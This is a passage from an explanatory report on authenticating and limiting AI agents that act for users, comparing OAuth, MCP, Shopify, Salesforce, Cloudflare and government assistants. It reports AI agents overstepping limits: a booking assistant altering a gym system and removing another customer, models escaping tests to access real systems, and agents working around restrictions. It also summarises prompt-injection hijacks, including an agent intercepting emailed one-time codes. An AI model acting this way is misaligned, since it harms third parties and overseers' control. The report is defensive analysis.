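Zhou and Zhang cite a 2025 proposal by South and co-authors for authenticated delegation, which links users, agents and permission scopes through existing identity protocols. The permit office could then use one chain of credentials to answer three of its four questions: who runs the agent, whom it represents and what it may do, instead of piecing the answers together from a signature, a login and its own records.

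Such a chain can grow long because an agent may pass part of its task to another agent. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey use tokens whose permissions can only shrink as they are passed on. If the resident's agent may read her permit but not cancel it, any agent it recruits can't cancel it either. But the tokens don't correct the original grant if the resident gave the first agent too many permissions.

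### The current MCP authorisation rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies OAuth to agents that call tools over the web. Its *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a city can offer its parking rules through an MCP server with no login. These authorisation rules date from the protocol's July 2026 revision. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, that revision refined existing OAuth practice and introduced no fundamentally new ideas about authorisation.

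For the resident's agent, the process might run as follows:

1. The agent asks for her permit without a token. The office's server refuses with the status code 401 and names the scope that the agent needs, such as "permit:read".
2. The agent's software finds the authorisation server and gives it a client identifier. The preferred kind is the web address of a document that describes the software.
3. The resident logs in through her browser and approves the request.
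4. The agent receives a token for the office's server and includes it in every request.
5. The agent tries to cancel the permit. The server refuses with the status code 403 and names the extra scope, such as "permit:cancel".
6. The agent's software requests a new token with both scopes, and the authorisation server can ask the resident to approve the addition.

This last stage is called step-up authorisation. It suits a tiered policy because the agent starts with permission to read and has to request more when it reaches a riskier operation. Under the strict version of the third rule, the office would never issue "permit:cancel" to an outside agent.

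The server must also check that the token was issued specifically for it. If the resident's agent presents a token for the car-park company's server, the permit office has to reject it, even if the same authorisation server issues tokens for both services. A server also must not pass on the tokens it receives. Without these rules, a dishonest service could use a token that an agent sent it to get into the resident's other accounts.

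Step-up authorisation has a drawback for state-changing operations. When the agent's software requests a new token, it is supposed to ask for the old scopes as well as the new one, so that the agent keeps the access it still needs. The new token may therefore still permit cancellations after the agent has made the one the resident wanted. If she has two permits and the scope covers both, the agent could cancel the second without asking her again. The office can limit this by making the token short-lived, accepting it for only one cancellation, or creating a separate scope for each permit.

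Zhou and Zhang similarly criticise the protocol's scopes as coarse, in contrast to research systems that tie authority to a particular operation. In one of these systems, SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of the operation. A custodian then checks the approval and carries out only the operation that matches it. The agent never holds the credentials. With such a system, the resident would approve "cancel permit 4417", and her agent could not use that approval to cancel any other permit.

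The MCP rules also leave the design of the authorisation server to whoever runs it, including how carefully it checks the resident's identity and how clearly it explains what she is approving. If the approval page shows only "manage your permits", she may not realise that she is allowing the agent to cancel one.

### When every check succeeds

The permit office could combine these methods by requiring a Web Bot Auth signature to identify the operator and an OAuth token to establish the resident's permission. Web Bot Auth lets an agent publish its keys through the same kind of document that serves as the preferred client identifier in MCP. If the signature and the token both point to the same document, the office has good evidence that the agent making the request is the one the resident approved.

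If the resident has already given the agent permission to cancel permits, these checks would still let through a cancellation prompted by the hidden line on the car-selling page. The signature would cover the method, path and body, the nonce would be new, and the token would include the right scope.

None of the methods in the table shows that the agent hasn't been hijacked by an attacker, or that the person meant this particular action. Asking the person to confirm each cancellation, like Mouzouni's strong approval, would help more than a stronger signature, though it wouldn't work if the person approved carelessly.

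| Method | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Nothing by itself, because the client writes it | The operator, the person and the permission |
| IP address | Which network address the request came from | Which firm is using the address, the person and the permission |
| Web Bot Auth signature | The holder of a key published at a known web address signed certain parts of the request | Who is behind the address, whether they are honest, the person and the permission |
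| Trusted Agent Protocol signature | An agent registered with the payment network signed the request and tagged it as browsing or paying | Whether the tag reflects the shopper's instructions |
| OAuth access token | The authorisation server granted a client certain scopes until a certain time | Whether the same client is now using the token, and whether the user has since revoked it, unless the service checks |
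| MCP authorisation | The same as OAuth, and that the token is meant for this server | The same as OAuth, and how carefully the authorisation server checked the user |
| Authenticated delegation, as proposed | A link between a particular user, a particular agent and a set of scopes | Whether the user wanted each action that the scopes allow |

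## Where do organisations draw the lines today?

Organisations differ widely in what they let AI agents do. Shopify lets approved outside agents complete purchases, and Salesforce lets them edit business records. Cloudflare stops even its own employees' agents from making some of the riskiest changes. Ukraine and Abu Dhabi have built state agents that carry out services, while Boston offers agents only its open data.

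### Outside agents that can buy and edit

Shopify provides the software behind many online shops, and agents can reach those shops through MCP servers. According to Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting*, what an agent may do depends on how it identifies itself:

- **Anonymous** agents can search the catalogue and fill a cart.
- **Signed** agents, which add an HTTP signature to their requests, can also use the checkout tools, except the one that completes a purchase.
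- **Token** agents hold an access token from Shopify. They can complete a purchase if the token carries that permission, and read orders if it carries a separate scope.

An outside agent can therefore spend a shopper's money, which the strict version of the policy forbids. The weaker version requires the organisation's approval and the shopper's mandate. The token's permission counts as the organisation's approval, but it is poor evidence of a mandate because it covers every purchase the agent completes with that token. An agent can also use a token linked to a signed-in customer, which identifies the buyer but doesn't show whether she wanted a particular purchase.

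Shopify does ask for one sign that a shopper is involved, the buyer's IP address. A token agent must send it with every tool call to a shop, even to view a cart. An agent running as a scheduled job with no buyer present has no address to send, so the call fails. But the agent supplies the address itself, so a dishonest one could presumably reuse an old address.

Reading an order takes more authority than changing a cart. An anonymous agent can add goods to a cart, which alters a record, but even a signed agent can't look up an order. An agent with a token and the right scope can read orders, but only those placed through it. This ranking makes sense if the shop judges the risk of disclosing data separately from the risk of changing it, because an unwanted cart does almost no harm, while an order can reveal what somebody bought and where they live. Permission to buy and permission to read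 orders are also separate, so a shop can grant one without the other.

Shopify's rate limits follow the same tiers and are stricter for checkout than for carts at every tier. In its global catalogue, which covers many shops, each identified client gets five requests a second by default, while all anonymous traffic shares a single limit. When an agent completes a purchase, it sends a key that identifies the attempt, so retrying with the same key doesn't buy the goods twice.

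Shopify chose to open its checkout to agents. Other platforms ban them in their terms of use. In some countries, open-banking rules require banks to accept payment requests from authorised outside firms.

Salesforce sells software that companies use to store their sales and customer records. It hosts MCP servers that let employees reach those records through agents such as Claude and ChatGPT, whose models and updates those companies usually don't control. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, the servers stay off until an administrator turns them on, administrators must register each client program by hand, and every user has to log in through a browser. In a post for developers, Salesforce recommends one registration per client, so that a company can control and audit ChatGPT and Claude separately.

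Once connected, the agent has the same permissions as its user. A salesperson's agent can delete a customer record only if she can delete it herself and the company has activated a server with a tool for it. Giving the agent the same permissions breaks Mouzouni's rule that an agent must have fewer permissions than its user. A company can follow the rule by activating only the read-only server, or by offering the agent a few predefined queries. Salesforce has also created a scope that covers only the MCP servers, because the older scope would open all of the platform's APIs to the agent.

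Salesforce doesn't let agents log in as themselves, and has no plans to, because it wants to trace every action to a named person. Its logs also show which requests came through MCP. But the person logs in when she connects the agent, not each time it acts. According to Salesforce, the token lasts a year unless an administrator shortens it. An agent could therefore delete a record months after anyone last approved anything, and Salesforce would still log the deletion under her name.

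Salesforce lets each company choose its own policy. A company that activates only the read-only server follows the strict version. One that activates a server with write tools follows something close to the weaker version, except that the administrator approves the client as a whole and the user's login serves as a very broad mandate.

### Limits on an organisation's own agents

The third rule lets an organisation-controlled agent perform any state-changing operation. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, is more cautious with the agents its employees use.

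Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain why in *WriteGuard*, using an invented engineer called Joe. One afternoon, thousands of bug tickets close under his name. It takes half an hour to find the cause, a background agent with a slightly too broad prompt. Repairing the damage is harder, because Joe was also closing tickets by hand and the system recorded everything as his work. Limiting the agent to Joe's permissions didn't prevent this, because Joe is allowed to close tickets.

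WriteGuard is the layer that Cloudflare put between its agents and its internal tools. It gives each tool one of four risk tiers:

- **Read only**, such as searching for tickets.
- **Minimal impact**, such as marking a notification as read.
- **Contained write**, such as adding a comment or proposing a code change.
- **Critical**, such as merging a code change into the main version or deleting records in bulk.

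When an agent writes a comment, WriteGuard labels it as the work of an agent acting for a named person and records the call. Cloudflare has switched off the merge tool for agents and requires a person to merge, because merging usually deploys the code to production. If an agent tries to merge anyway, WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool runs and records the attempt.

These checks run on the server because employees can turn off the confirmation prompts in their own software. That also casts doubt on whether Cloudflare fully controls the agents, as the earlier tests define control. Cloudflare controls the tools and can block any call, but employees write many of the instructions.

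The four tiers grade calls by what they change, not by what they disclose. WriteGuard lets read-only calls through unchanged, whether they return one ticket or a confidential file. The sample configuration also classes sending an email as a contained write and allows it, although the agent in Mouzouni's test leaked confidential prices by email. Cloudflare is now offering WriteGuard to customers in a private trial. Roe-Meschke and Johnson do not report how many harmful calls it has stopped.

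A system for running a cloud provider's network goes further. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe the access rules for more than 20 agents that work across hundreds of data centres. They don't name the provider, but all six work at Microsoft. In simplified form, the rules are:

| Who is acting | Monitoring data, office and development tools | Core platform | Network devices, through a proxy | Network devices, directly |
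|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | Read and write | Read, and write with temporary extra rights | Read and write with temporary extra rights | Emergencies only |
| AI agent | Read and write, within each tool's rules | Read only | Read only | Never |
| Workflow engine, which runs fixed procedures | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | Never |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Malik and colleagues describe agents as read-only, which doesn't fit the first column.)

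An agent that finds a fault can pass the repair to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have already written, reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes to live systems need approval from several people, and agents are not allowed to start that approval process, much as in Mouzouni's excluded group.

Malik and colleagues justify the ban by the agents' unpredictability, whereas a playbook always follows the same steps. They therefore draw the line according to how predictable the software is, while the strict policy draws it according to whether the organisation owns the agent. If they are right, ownership isn't enough to justify letting an agent make high-risk changes.

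Playbooks still leave some judgement to the agent, which recommends when to use them. Steps that are safe in general may be harmful on the wrong device or at the wrong moment. The provider can reduce this risk with rules about context, for example by allowing an operation only during an active incident and on at most ten devices.

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues counted no unauthorised writes, and their system blocked all 47 attempts they detected to gain extra privileges. These are the designers' own figures, with no comparison system. A harmful change that the rules permitted would not count as unauthorised, and the count of 47 excludes any attempts that went unnoticed. The system also wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two a day at the reported rate of 450 daily agent operations. An agent can work only while the person it acts for has an active session, which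 causes trouble when something breaks at night.

### Agents that governments run

Diia, Ukraine's national website and app for public services, opened its assistant, Diia.AI, for public testing in September 2025. In *Diia.AI*, Fedorov, writing as the country's digital minister, said the assistant gave advice and also delivered services in the chat, starting with income certificates. *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2026) adds residency certificates for adults and children, and a way to deal with traffic fines, to the list of services.

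These services bind the user less than the word "agent" might suggest. A certificate documents her own records and doesn't change her rights, so issuing one is close to an authenticated read. For a fine, the assistant sends a notice and a payment link, and she pays it herself. *ДіяAI меняет формат общения с государством*, on the news site 24tv.ua, reports that some operations, such as producing legally significant documents, may require her electronic signature. Ukraine therefore seems to leave at least some binding steps to the user, although the third rule would let the state's agent take them.

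Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini model, which raises the earlier problem of a vendor receiving residents' data. Digital State UA's *Diia.AI* describes how the system is meant to avoid it:

1. The user logs in and consents.
2. A filter removes names, addresses, document numbers and other identifiers from her request.
3. The model receives only the substance, such as "the user wants to open a business".
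4. The assistant contacts the relevant government system through MCP.
5. Diia adds her personal details to the answer on its own servers.

If the filter works, an attacker who hijacks the model can't make it reveal details it never received. The account comes from a Ukrainian technology industry group and quotes managers of Kitsoft, the company that built the connection, so it is not an independent test of the filter.

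Abu Dhabi lets its public services app, TAMM, do more. According to Apolitical's *TAMM*, the app's assistant can complete many services for the user. In October 2025, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced AutoGov, a feature that would use preferences set in advance to renew licences, pay utility bills and book routine healthcare appointments without a new request each time. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, described AutoGov more narrowly, as renewing "certain licences and medical appointments".

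Some of these are consequential operations because they spend the user's money or renew a legal permission. AutoGov still fits the strict policy because the government runs it. Its weak point is the mandate, a preference the user may have set months earlier. In *Abu Dhabi's AI service Tamm to be made available to international governments* (2026), one business owner told Khaleej Times that he was waiting for a renewal reminder when he got a notification that his licence had already been renewed. He was pleased, but an owner who had decided to close his business might not have been.

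Other governments start the process themselves but ask the citizen to confirm at the end. Apolitical's essay on citizen agents gives the example of family benefits in Estonia and Portugal, where the state learns of a birth, checks whether the family is eligible and proposes a payment for the parent to accept. These systems follow fixed rules and don't need a language model. Abu Dhabi could add the same confirmation step to AutoGov, though the service would be less convenient. Khaleej Times reports that AutoGov has saved residents 17 million dirhams in late fees, and some of those savings presumably came from people who would have forgotten to confirm. That figure doesn't show how often AutoGov renews or pays for something by mistake.

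### What outside agents can do with public services

Neither Ukraine nor Abu Dhabi appears to offer outside agents an official way to order these services. Digital State UA describes the MCP connection as a link between Diia's own assistant and government systems. Ukraine could open a similar link to other agents, but Diia's internal use of MCP doesn't mean that it has. Abu Dhabi's announcement likewise covers only TAMM's own functions. A user's agent might still be able to reach the services through her browser login.

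Boston has started by opening access to outside agents, so far only for public reads. The Burnes Center calls the city's approach a middle path between blocking agents and admitting them without safeguards. MCP Market's *Boston Core*, a listing of software from the city's technology department, describes "safe, read-only access" to the open data portal. Agents can use the software to search for datasets, see what their fields mean and run queries, but not to see residents' private records or file requests.

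The city launched the server in October 2025. Its chief information officer, Santi Garces, told StateScoop that he still planned to open it to everyone's AI tools in the coming months. He told Data-Smart City Solutions, in *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, that an official route would make the city more comfortable keeping less secure tools away from its systems. On this reasoning, open public reads help a city restrict agents elsewhere, because it can direct honest agents to a better source before it blocks those that scrape its pages.

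Boston's server complies with the strict policy, but it doesn't test the second and third rules, because it holds nothing private and changes nothing.

The table compares the official routes for agents and leaves out what an agent might do with a person's browser login.

| System | Public reads | Private reads | Reversible changes | Consequential changes | Compared with the strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
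| Shopify | Any agent | Token agents with the order scope, for orders placed through them | Any agent can fill a cart | Token agents with permission to buy | Departs from it |
| Salesforce's hosted servers | Not their purpose | Registered agents, with the user's permissions | The same, if the company activates write tools | The same | Depart from it unless the company activates only read tools |
| Cloudflare's WriteGuard | Employees' agents | Employees' agents | Employees' agents | People only, for tools that Cloudflare has switched off | Stricter on the company's own agents |
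| Cloud network described by Malik and colleagues | Not its purpose | The provider's agents | The provider's agents, in some tools | People and fixed procedures | Stricter on the provider's own agents |
| Boston's open data server | Agents that connect to it | None | None | None | Complies, with only public reads on offer |
| Diia.AI | The state's assistant | The state's assistant, for a logged-in user | The state's assistant can create an application | The user pays fines and may have to sign | Complies, and leaves some steps to the user |
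| TAMM | The state's assistant | The state's assistant | The state's software, such as booking an appointment | The state's software, under the user's preferences | Complies |

### Whether a good record should move the line

Several of these organisations began with read-only access and expanded it later. All of Cloudflare's internal MCP servers started as read-only. Staff in engineering, sales and customer support then asked for tools that could take actions. Roe-Meschke and Johnson attribute this partly to better models and growing experience. Cloudflare built WriteGuard before it widened write access.

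Boston may follow a similar path. Garces told Rodriguez Alvarez that the city chose open data as a low-risk place to start. In the Data-Smart City Solutions interview, he named permits and recreation facility reservations as systems an MCP server could connect to. For either, the city would need to know whom an agent represents. It is building a reusable digital identity for residents, and Civic Roundtable's *Spotlight on Service* reports that the first version is already used to register the city's suppliers. Abu Dhabi is instead extending its own agent. Gulf News' *From TAMM to AI courts* describes a planned addition, GovIQ, that would look for services, fill in forms and follow up applications with the user's consent.

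Malik and colleagues reject the idea that agents can earn the right to start high-risk changes, however well they have performed. Their agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set, often because they hallucinated abilities, and the system refused those calls. Eight months without an unauthorised write are therefore evidence that the restrictions worked, but little evidence of what the agents would have done without them. Similarly, a permit office that gave its assistant read-only access for a year would learn how well the assistant answers questions, but not how often it would cancel the wrong permit.

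## Why reserve state-changing operations for the organisation's own agents?

Under the strict policy, the permit office's assistant may cancel a resident's permit but the resident's own agent may not, even if both run on the same language model. Of the five main arguments for treating them differently, some depend on who controls the agent, and others concern testing, reversibility or volume.

### An attacker may hijack an outside agent

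1. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads.
2. The office can't test an outside agent, so it doesn't know how likely a hijack is.
3. The office shouldn't let an agent change records unless it knows that risk.

Therefore, the office shouldn't let outside agents change records.

There is good evidence that instructions hidden in the content an agent reads can hijack it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 leading models. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Across 41 scenarios, participants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked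 in about half the scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which agent will read the page.

Newer models resist prompt injection better in the tests that their developers publish. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison, which used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

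In Anthropic's own test of browser use, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without added safeguards. With them, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. The safeguards scan what the model reads for planted instructions and review risky actions before they run. The remaining risk may not be zero, because even a true success rate of 2.3% would give a 5% chance of no successes in 129 independent scenarios. Attackers can also adapt to safeguards once they know about them.

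Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so the office must also consider users who ask their agents to do harm.

A low success rate per attempt can add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the lowest rate in the contest, 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

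Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and The Space Lab. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Success if attempts were independent | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
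| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula gives too high a figure because each published rate is an average over scenarios, and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the average is 0.5% because half the attempts succeed in one scenario out of 100 and none succeed in the other 99. An attacker who makes 200 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario then has about a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% the formula gives.

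For the permit office, a single page that many agents read may be a more relevant danger. If 200 residents' agents read the same page and each has a 0.5% chance of being hijacked, one will be hijacked on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

The second premise is also plausible, because the risk depends on details that a request doesn't reveal. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that in a graphical one, attackers with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Of the attacks on Opus 4.5, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% against the model with improved safeguards. If the office knew which model a resident's agent used but not which safeguards it had, it could misjudge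 the risk by a factor of almost six.

Commercial products have also failed outside the developers' tests. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the security firm Zenity showed they could hijack agents in browsers and extensions from five companies. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, they hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. One hijacked agent got past two-step logins by waiting for one-time codes to arrive by email. The permit office therefore couldn't treat an emailed code as proof that the resident herself had approved a cancellation. Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw the researchers reported.

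But an organisation's own agents also read text from strangers. In another Zenity demonstration, a hijacked ChatGPT agent ordered something cheap from Amazon and then persuaded Amazon's own shopping assistant to swap it for an Xbox. The strict policy would not have prevented this, because Amazon's agent made the change. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. (PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that agents are vulnerable.)

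Hijacking the organisation's assistant can also do more damage than hijacking a user's agent. If the resident's token covers only her own permit, an attacker who hijacks her agent can cancel only that permit, while one who hijacks an assistant with access to every account could cancel thousands.

The office can reduce this risk in an assistant it controls by testing it with hostile emails before release and by keeping the agent that reads emails separate from the one that changes records. But an independent laboratory could also test an outside agent, provided the office could confirm that the version calling its systems was the one that passed. The risk is therefore a reason to require tested agents with narrow access, whoever owns them.

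### An outside agent may misunderstand the service

1. An agent can submit wrong data because it has misunderstood the service's rules, even without an attacker.
2. The office can correct its own agent's misunderstandings, but not those of an outside agent.

Therefore, the office should let only its own agents submit data that changes records.

Liivak says an agent may also choose the wrong type of document or miss a step that another public body requires. Staff then have to correct the submission, and any errors they miss remain in official registers. He blames the service when its rules are unclear. People fill such gaps with what they have learnt from living in a country, but nobody has written that knowledge down for agents.

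His evidence comes from a study by Nortal and the Open Data Institute of ten AI projects in British councils. The projects succeeded or stalled because of the data around the model, not the model. Those that expanded had better descriptions of their data, agreed identifiers, version control and automatic validation. Ten projects is a small sample, and Nortal sells this kind of work. The result also counts against the second premise, because the councils had these problems with their own AI projects.

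In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that someone had used to book classes at an Australian gym. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and couldn't undo the removal. The Directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant.

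Clearer instructions might have helped, but the booking system also needed to prevent one customer's agent from changing another customer's place. A written rule that only the gym's own agents may make changes would not have helped if the system had still accepted that agent's request.

Liivak recommends machine-readable descriptions of the regulations, of each service's requirements and the other services it depends on, and of what the data means. The permit office could use them to state that a cancellation takes effect at once, that the district has a waiting list and that the resident may not get her permit back.

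The office could also validate requests, for example by rejecting a cancellation if the number plate doesn't match the permit. Validation wouldn't catch a plausible mistake, such as cancelling the wrong permit when a resident has two. To prevent that, the office could show her the permit number and the car, and ask her to confirm.

The office's assistant doesn't have a clear advantage here. It may know the rules better, but the resident's agent may know more about her, for example from the email confirming which car she has sold. Controlling the assistant matters mainly after someone discovers a misunderstanding. The office can then correct its own assistant for all residents at once, but must wait for other companies to correct theirs. In the meantime, it can refuse requests that contain the mistake if it can recognise them.

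### Only the organisation's own agent can be stopped, corrected and fully logged

1. Any agent will sometimes make a harmful change.
2. To limit the damage, the office has to stop the agent, find out what went wrong and correct it.
3. It can do all of this only with an agent it controls.

Therefore, only agents that the office controls should make changes.

In its technical standard for government agencies that run their own agents, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks for much the same control as the earlier tests. It also calls for auditable logs of the agent's reasoning and a shutdown that also ends the agent's access.

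The permit office can't impose most of this on a resident's agent. If that agent cancels the wrong permit, the office can see the request but not what led to it. The agent may have misunderstood the form, followed a hidden instruction on a web page or acted on the resident's own mistaken instruction. If its own assistant made the mistake, the office could read what came before the request and look for other residents affected by the same fault.

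The office can still log or refuse an outside agent's requests, revoke its token (with some delay) and restore its own records. Whether it can repair the damage depends on the operation. If an agent cancels the resident's permit in a full district and another driver takes her place, the office has the same trouble reversing the cancellation whether the agent was its own or an outside one.

Organisations have also lost control of their own agents. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three other organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and accessed the production infrastructure of Hugging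 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These incidents support part of the argument, because Anthropic had records of what its models did and could find the incidents later. But control didn't prevent the break-ins, and another company's disclosure prompted the review. Tests of hacking ability are also weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would do harm.

A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less severe behaviour, some of it during ordinary internal use. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases in the report involved American federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

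One organisation's own agent can be an outside agent to another. Anthropic could choose the model, read its logs and stop it, but the website that received the form could only accept or refuse the request. The third rule would require that website to refuse, but it would not protect Anthropic's own systems from Anthropic's agents.

The argument also depends on full logs being more useful than they are. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents produce very large logs with much repetition, and that some tools operate outside the organisation's monitoring. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them. If the office's assistant cancels one permit a minute and staff check the log every hour, the assistant could wrongly cancel 60 permits before anyone notices. A delay before each cancellation takes effect would limit the damage more reliably than a longer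 log.

### Responsibility is clearer when the organisation owns the agent

1. When a change causes harm, someone should answer for it.
2. If the office's agent made the change, the office answers for it. If an outside agent did, several parties can blame one another.

Therefore, the office should make changes only through its own agents.

Suppose the hidden line on the car-selling page makes the resident's agent cancel her permit. She may blame the company that makes the agent, and that company may blame the web page or say the office should have asked her to confirm. If the office's own assistant had made the same mistake, she would at least know to complain to the office.

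Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this a "problem of many hands" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) and argue that it makes accountability hard to trace in large systems of agents. They focus mainly on networks of agents that together might do things none could do alone. The paper discusses future risks and doesn't measure how often disputes over responsibility arise. One of their proposed safeguards is to have a person check code, payments and messages from agents before they affect real systems. This safeguard doesn't depend on who owns the agents.

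An organisation can't always tell what caused a mistake, even when it owns all the agents involved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of several agents that jointly approve payments or update records for one organisation. Each agent handles only part of the task and the logs are in separate pieces, so the organisation may struggle to work out which agent or design choice caused an error. It is still responsible for the error, but it may not know how to prevent it from happening again.

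An agreement can also settle much of this in advance. A car-park company could accept responsibility for its agent's mistakes as a condition of access. For a user's agent, the office could keep the resident's mandate and a record of what she confirmed. If she wanted to cancel permit 4417 and the agent cancelled another, the office could use these to check whether the agent had gone beyond its mandate or she had confirmed the wrong permit herself.

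This works much less well with unidentified agents, because the office can't make an agreement with a party it can't find. Even so, clear responsibility doesn't make errors less likely. If the office has its own assistant make every change, it also becomes responsible for mistakes that a resident or an agent's maker might otherwise have answered for.

### Outside agents may flood the service

1. Agents make requests so cheap that people may send more than a service can handle.
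2. The office can limit its own agents, but it can't control how many outside agents people use.

Therefore, the office should keep outside agents from submitting requests.

People could make more requests if each one took less work. Suppose a resident has a £60 parking fine and a 30% chance of winning an appeal, so an appeal is worth £18 to her on average. Writing it would take two hours, and she values her time at £15 an hour, or £30 in total, so she doesn't appeal. If a language model cuts the work to ten minutes, the time is worth only £2.50 to her, and she appeals. The office then has another case to decide, although her chance of winning hasn't changed.

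Schmitz and colleagues looked for signs of this in 13 areas of government in 12 countries. Language models searched the web for services that might be affected, and a person reviewed the candidates and checked the final cases. The researchers kept a case only if it met three conditions:

- there was a plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper;
- there was evidence that demand had changed;
- an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

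The 84 cases mentioned earlier came from an initial pool of 2,288 candidate services. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50; both changes occurred in 42. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters in the German cases ran to more than 4,000 pages.

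The study can't show how much of the increase AI caused. Officials may be wrong about the reason for a surge, and only 25 cases have figures over time. In some of those, demand began rising before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. But the conditions probably exclude many real cases, because nobody publicly attributed them to AI.

Even if the officials are right, blocking agents would not have stopped most of these surges, because people submitted almost all of the AI-written text by hand. Under the strict policy, a resident could still have her agent draft a 4,000-page appeal and then submit it herself.

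This could change if agents start submitting requests themselves on a large scale. Schmitz and colleagues include blocking bots or restricting their permissions among the measures a government could introduce quickly. They also found a few organised campaigns, including mass freedom-of-information requests and challenges to voters' registration, where automation could do more harm. However, they judge the effects of flooding to be moderate so far.

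Limits on each person would address the volume more directly. If the permit office accepts one appeal per fine, it doesn't matter how many agents the resident uses. As with appointment holds, the office has to know who she is, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services. A cap on appeals doesn't make each appeal shorter, so the office would also need a short form or a limit on length. (Fees reduce demand too, but they deter poorer residents most.)

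The office should limit its own agents as well. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fault in which agents within one organisation keep replanning and passing unclear tasks to one another until they strain the organisation's computers. The office can shut down its own agents more easily than thousands of residents' agents, but it can apply a rate limit to both.

### What the joint guidance advises for an organisation's own agents

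*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is much more cautious than the third rule about what an organisation's own agents may do. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests that organisations consider whether they could simplify or abandon a repetitive process before giving it to an agent.

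A person should approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. The agencies' examples include resetting a system and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could skip the check. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, since an attacker could use a hijacked agent to remove the evidence.

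The agencies are also concerned that an agent approved for routine, low-risk work may move on to something riskier, so even such an agent may need approval for high-impact tasks. Their guidance gives the example of an agent that has permission to install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install one and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its access allows it to.

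The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they all use the same model, because the same planted instruction might hijack each of them. A fixed rule, such as a limit of one permit cancellation per resident per day, would give the office a more independent check.

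Under this guidance, the permit office's assistant could reasonably switch a resident's reminders to email, but a person should approve a cancellation. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access in stages and reducing it after a failure. They also recommend sorting actions by likely impact and reversibility, much as the five questions do. This is expert advice, and the agencies acknowledge that methods for testing agents are still immature. The advice fits the practice of the cloud provider that bars its own agents from changing network devices directly.

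### Which arguments depend on control

The third rule treats all outside agents alike, but the five arguments don't apply to them equally.

| Argument | What it mainly depends on | What could address it without a complete ban |
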